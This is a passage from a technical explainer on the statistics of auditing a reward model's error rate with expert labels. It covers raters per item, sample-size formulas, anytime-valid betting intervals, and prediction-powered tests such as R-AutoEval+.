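which is smallest at k = 1. A further verdict on the same pair averages out only the differences between doctors, while a verdict on a new pair also averages out the differences between pairs. With one doctor per pair, the variance is (U + W)/L, which equals p(1 − p)/L. The ordinary formula therefore already includes the doctors' disagreement.

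Suppose the average error rate is 20% and two doctors disagree on 20% of pairs. Two doctors disagree on a pair with probability 2θᵢ(1 − θᵢ), so W is half of 20%, or 0.10, and U is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.10 = 0.06.

| Doctors per pair | Pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 2 | 100 | ±6.5 points |
| 4 | 50 | ±8.1 points |

The answer changes if the target is the verdict of the majority of doctors. Imagine that the reward model departs from the majority on 20% of pairs, and that any single doctor departs from the majority on a random 10%. An audit with one doctor per pair would then report 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% on average, because it counts some of the doctors' slips as the reward model's errors. More pairs would not remove this bias. Taking the majority verdict of several doctors reduces it, but leaves fewer pairs:

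| Doctors per pair | Pairs | Average estimate | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 26.0% | 3.1 points | 6.8 points |
| 3 | 67 | 21.7% | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 5 | 40 | 20.5% | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

Three doctors per pair is the best choice here. With a much larger budget, bias would matter more than sampling error, and five would be better.

Several doctors per pair can also make sense when each pair has a fixed cost, such as removing personal details from a patient's record. If preparing a pair costs f times as much as one verdict, two doctors per pair are better than one when f is above 2U/W. In the example, preparing a pair would have to cost more than 1.2 times as much as a verdict. The pairs in the medical pool already exist, and every doctor has to read them from the beginning, so the fixed cost is close to zero.

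To measure how much of the error rate comes from the doctors, an auditor also needs second opinions on some pairs. The auditor could label 160 pairs once and send 40 of them to another doctor. The interval for the error rate, computed from the 160 original verdicts alone, is then ±6.2 points instead of ±5.5. If the two doctors differ on 8 of the 40 pairs, the Wilson interval for their disagreement rate runs from 10.5% to 34.8%. That range is wide, but it can show whether doctors disagree rarely or about as often as the reward model appears to err.

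### Why published advice conflicts

Empirical studies disagree about whether to collect one rating per item or several. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one. They had professional translators rate machine-translated text, with three translators for each document, and drew subsets of the nearly 140,000 ratings to simulate repeated evaluations. They measured how often a repeat evaluation preserved the order of every pair of systems that the original had found significantly different. With the same total number of ratings, one rating per document consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

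In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) suggest that as many as 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile. They simulated ratings with distributions fitted to real datasets, such as judgments of toxic comments, and tested how easily they could tell a near-perfect model from a slightly distorted copy. More raters on fewer items made the difference easier to detect when they scored the models by mean absolute error, but more items worked better when they counted only which model came closer on each item.

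Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different metrics. The translation study ranks systems by their average score, so one rater's harshness on one item can cancel another's leniency on another item. Mean absolute error discards the sign of each item's error before averaging, so rating noise cannot cancel between items. Suppose one model predicts each item's true average rating exactly on a scale from 0 to 1, another is always 0.1 too high, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3. With one rater per item, the models' mean absolute errors are almost the same, at 0.24 and 0.25. With 100 raters per item, they are 0.02 and 0.10.

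Even for a single metric, the best number of raters per item depends on the data. Pandita and colleagues looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to detect a model with 30% of its responses scrambled. The table shows how many raters per item worked best at that total.

| Metric | Chatbot safety | Offensive language | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common rating | 40 | 100 | 1 |
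| Mean absolute error | 100 | 100 | 20 |

These numbers are a poor guide for a small audit. The totals ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and the original toxicity data had only five ratings per comment, so the simulation had to reuse them to imitate 20 raters. Riley and colleagues tested only rankings, with at most three ratings per item, and caution that their advice may not suit non-experts.

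One doctor per pair is the right default for estimating an error rate based on the average expert verdict, because that rate is a plain average. It is also the right default for comparing two reward models by that rate, because one verdict scores both models on the pair. Riley and colleagues found a large benefit from having the same person rate every system's output for a document, and a pairwise audit gets that benefit automatically.

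### Turning a target width into a number of labels

The formula that gave 1,540 labels for ±2 points with uniform sampling extends to other designs. If v is the variance per label and g is the design effect, an interval of ±w requires

n = 1.96² × v × g / w².

For the medical pool, v is 0.16 with uniform sampling and 0.12 with proportional stratification by disagreement.

| Target interval | Uniform | Stratified | Uniform choice of prompts, four pairs each |
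|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 47 | 117 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 185 | 468 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 513 | 1,298 |

With stratification, 200 labels are just enough for a precision of ±5 points. An auditor who wants that precision for each of five topics needs about five times as many labels.

To show that errors are rare, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 5% or less on the error rate, the auditor needs 59 labels if the reward model makes no errors on them, or 93 if it makes at most one. For a bound of 1%, the numbers are 299 and 473. The larger sample is often worth buying because a good reward model is more likely to pass. One with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of making no errors on 59 labels, but a 76% chance of making at most one on 93.

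### Checking the results before the audit is finished

The ordinary interval's 95% coverage applies to one calculation at a sample size chosen in advance, so it does not hold if the auditor buys labels in batches and stops once the result looks good. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 20%, and the auditor computes an interval after 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels, stopping as soon as one excludes 20%. Each interval has a 5% chance of excluding 20%, but the auditor checks up to four times. Under the normal approximation, about 13% of such audits end with an interval that excludes the true rate. With 20 evenly spaced checks, about 25% do.

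If the auditor plans only a few checks, wider intervals solve the problem. For two checks, the auditor can use 97.5% intervals, so that the chance of either one missing the true value is at most 5%. With 200 labels, each interval is then ±6.3 points instead of ±5.5.

An auditor can check an *anytime-valid* interval as often as they like and stop for any reason because, with at least 95% probability, the interval contains the true rate at every moment of the audit. Auditors can construct one by betting against each possible error rate.

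Consider the claim that the reward model is wrong on 40% of pairs. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against this claim before each verdict from a random pair. The money grows by a third if the reward model is right and falls by half if it is wrong. If the claim is true, the average factor is

0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1,

so the game is fair. A gambler in a fair game who cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore reject the claim if the money ever reaches $20. Running such a game for every possible rate and keeping the rates that the auditor has not rejected gives a 95% anytime-valid interval.

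If the true error rate is 20%, the bet against 40% typically reaches $20 after about 33 labels. A bet against 25% would take about 430, even with the best possible stakes. By comparison, an ordinary interval for a fixed sample size reaches ±5 points with 246 labels. An auditor does not know the best stakes and must learn them from earlier verdicts or spread the money over several strategies, which takes more labels. Betting is therefore most useful for stopping early when a reward model's error rate is far above or below the rate that matters.

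### Adaptive auditing with anytime-valid intervals

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines betting with active selection. Cheap AI judges score every item as it arrives. After at least 30 uniformly sampled labels, the method uses the human labels so far to estimate how unpredictable each new label is, measured as a standard deviation. It requests the label with probability proportional to that estimate, subject to a minimum for every item. It then corrects for the unequal probabilities, as in active statistical inference, and bets on the corrected values.

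The team tested it on a task close to a reward model audit, estimating how often one AI judge agreed with human votes on 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. The true agreement rate was about 62%. To estimate it to within about ±5 percentage points, the method needed about 870 human labels on average. The best competing method, robust sampling with a betting interval added, needed about 1,100.

The saving of 21% is useful, but most of those labels pay for the right to stop at any time. An ordinary interval from a uniform sample of fixed size would need

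1.96² × 0.62 × 0.38 / 0.05² ≈ 362

labels for the same width, with no AI judges at all. Gao and colleagues also report savings that imply about 450 labels for a width of 0.15. With 200 labels, their interval would therefore probably be at least ±11 points, compared with ±6.7 for an ordinary interval from a uniform sample. An auditor whose whole budget is 200 should normally fix the sample size in advance.

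On simulated data, when every method computed one interval at the end, the new method's intervals were 4% to 6% narrower than those of the best competing method. With about 500 labels, they were 0.070 wide. The anytime-valid version, whose intervals are wider because they must stay valid under repeated checking, needed 620 labels to reach a width of 0.10.

The simulations also tested simpler rules for choosing which items people label. Favouring items on which the AI judges were unsure worked about as well as uniform sampling, and favouring items on which they disagreed worked markedly worse. Disagreement between the judges was a poor guide to how unpredictable the human label was.

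### Testing whether a reward model is good enough

Sometimes a developer needs only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the error rate is below 30%. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents R-AutoEval+, a test for such questions. Like PPI, it uses cheap labels, but its error guarantee holds at any sample size.

The method bets against the claim that the error rate is above the limit. For each expert label, it bets on a corrected value,

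e + λ × (average of d over a batch of unlabelled pairs − d),

where e is 1 if the doctor finds the reward model wrong and d is 1 if the lay label disagrees with it. Each expert label gets its own batch, which in the medical pool would contain 49 pairs. As in PPI, the corrected value has the right average for any λ chosen in advance. If the developer accepts a 10% risk of wrongly passing a bad model, the model passes once $1 has grown to $10.

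An earlier version fixed λ at 1 and could need more expert labels than a test that used no cheap labels. One reason is that the corrected value can then range from −1 to 2, while a plain verdict is always 0 or 1, so the auditor has to bet less to avoid losing everything on one extreme value. R-AutoEval+ instead runs bets for many values of λ from 0 to 1 at once and moves money towards those that have earned the most. In a simulation with judges that were right 99%, 90% and 70% of the time, the money gathered around λ values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 respectively, so with the least accurate judge the method in effect used only human labels.

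Park and colleagues used betting tests to find the smallest compressed version of a language model that lost no more than 10% of its performance. The tests kept the loss within that limit, but choosing by the plain average score, from either human labels or an AI judge, sometimes selected a model that had lost more.

The guarantee against wrongly passing a bad model holds however accurate the judge is, provided the samples are random and independent. The guarantee of saving labels is weaker. Park and colleagues prove that R-AutoEval+ needs no more expert labels than either the human-only test or the earlier version if the accepted risk of a wrong pass is sufficiently small, but their proof does not establish that 5% or 10% is small enough.

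The number of labels needed depends heavily on the limit. With expert labels alone, the best possible stakes and a 10% risk of a wrong pass, a reward model with a true error rate of 20% would typically need about 90 labels to pass a limit of 30%, and about 330 to pass a limit of 25%.
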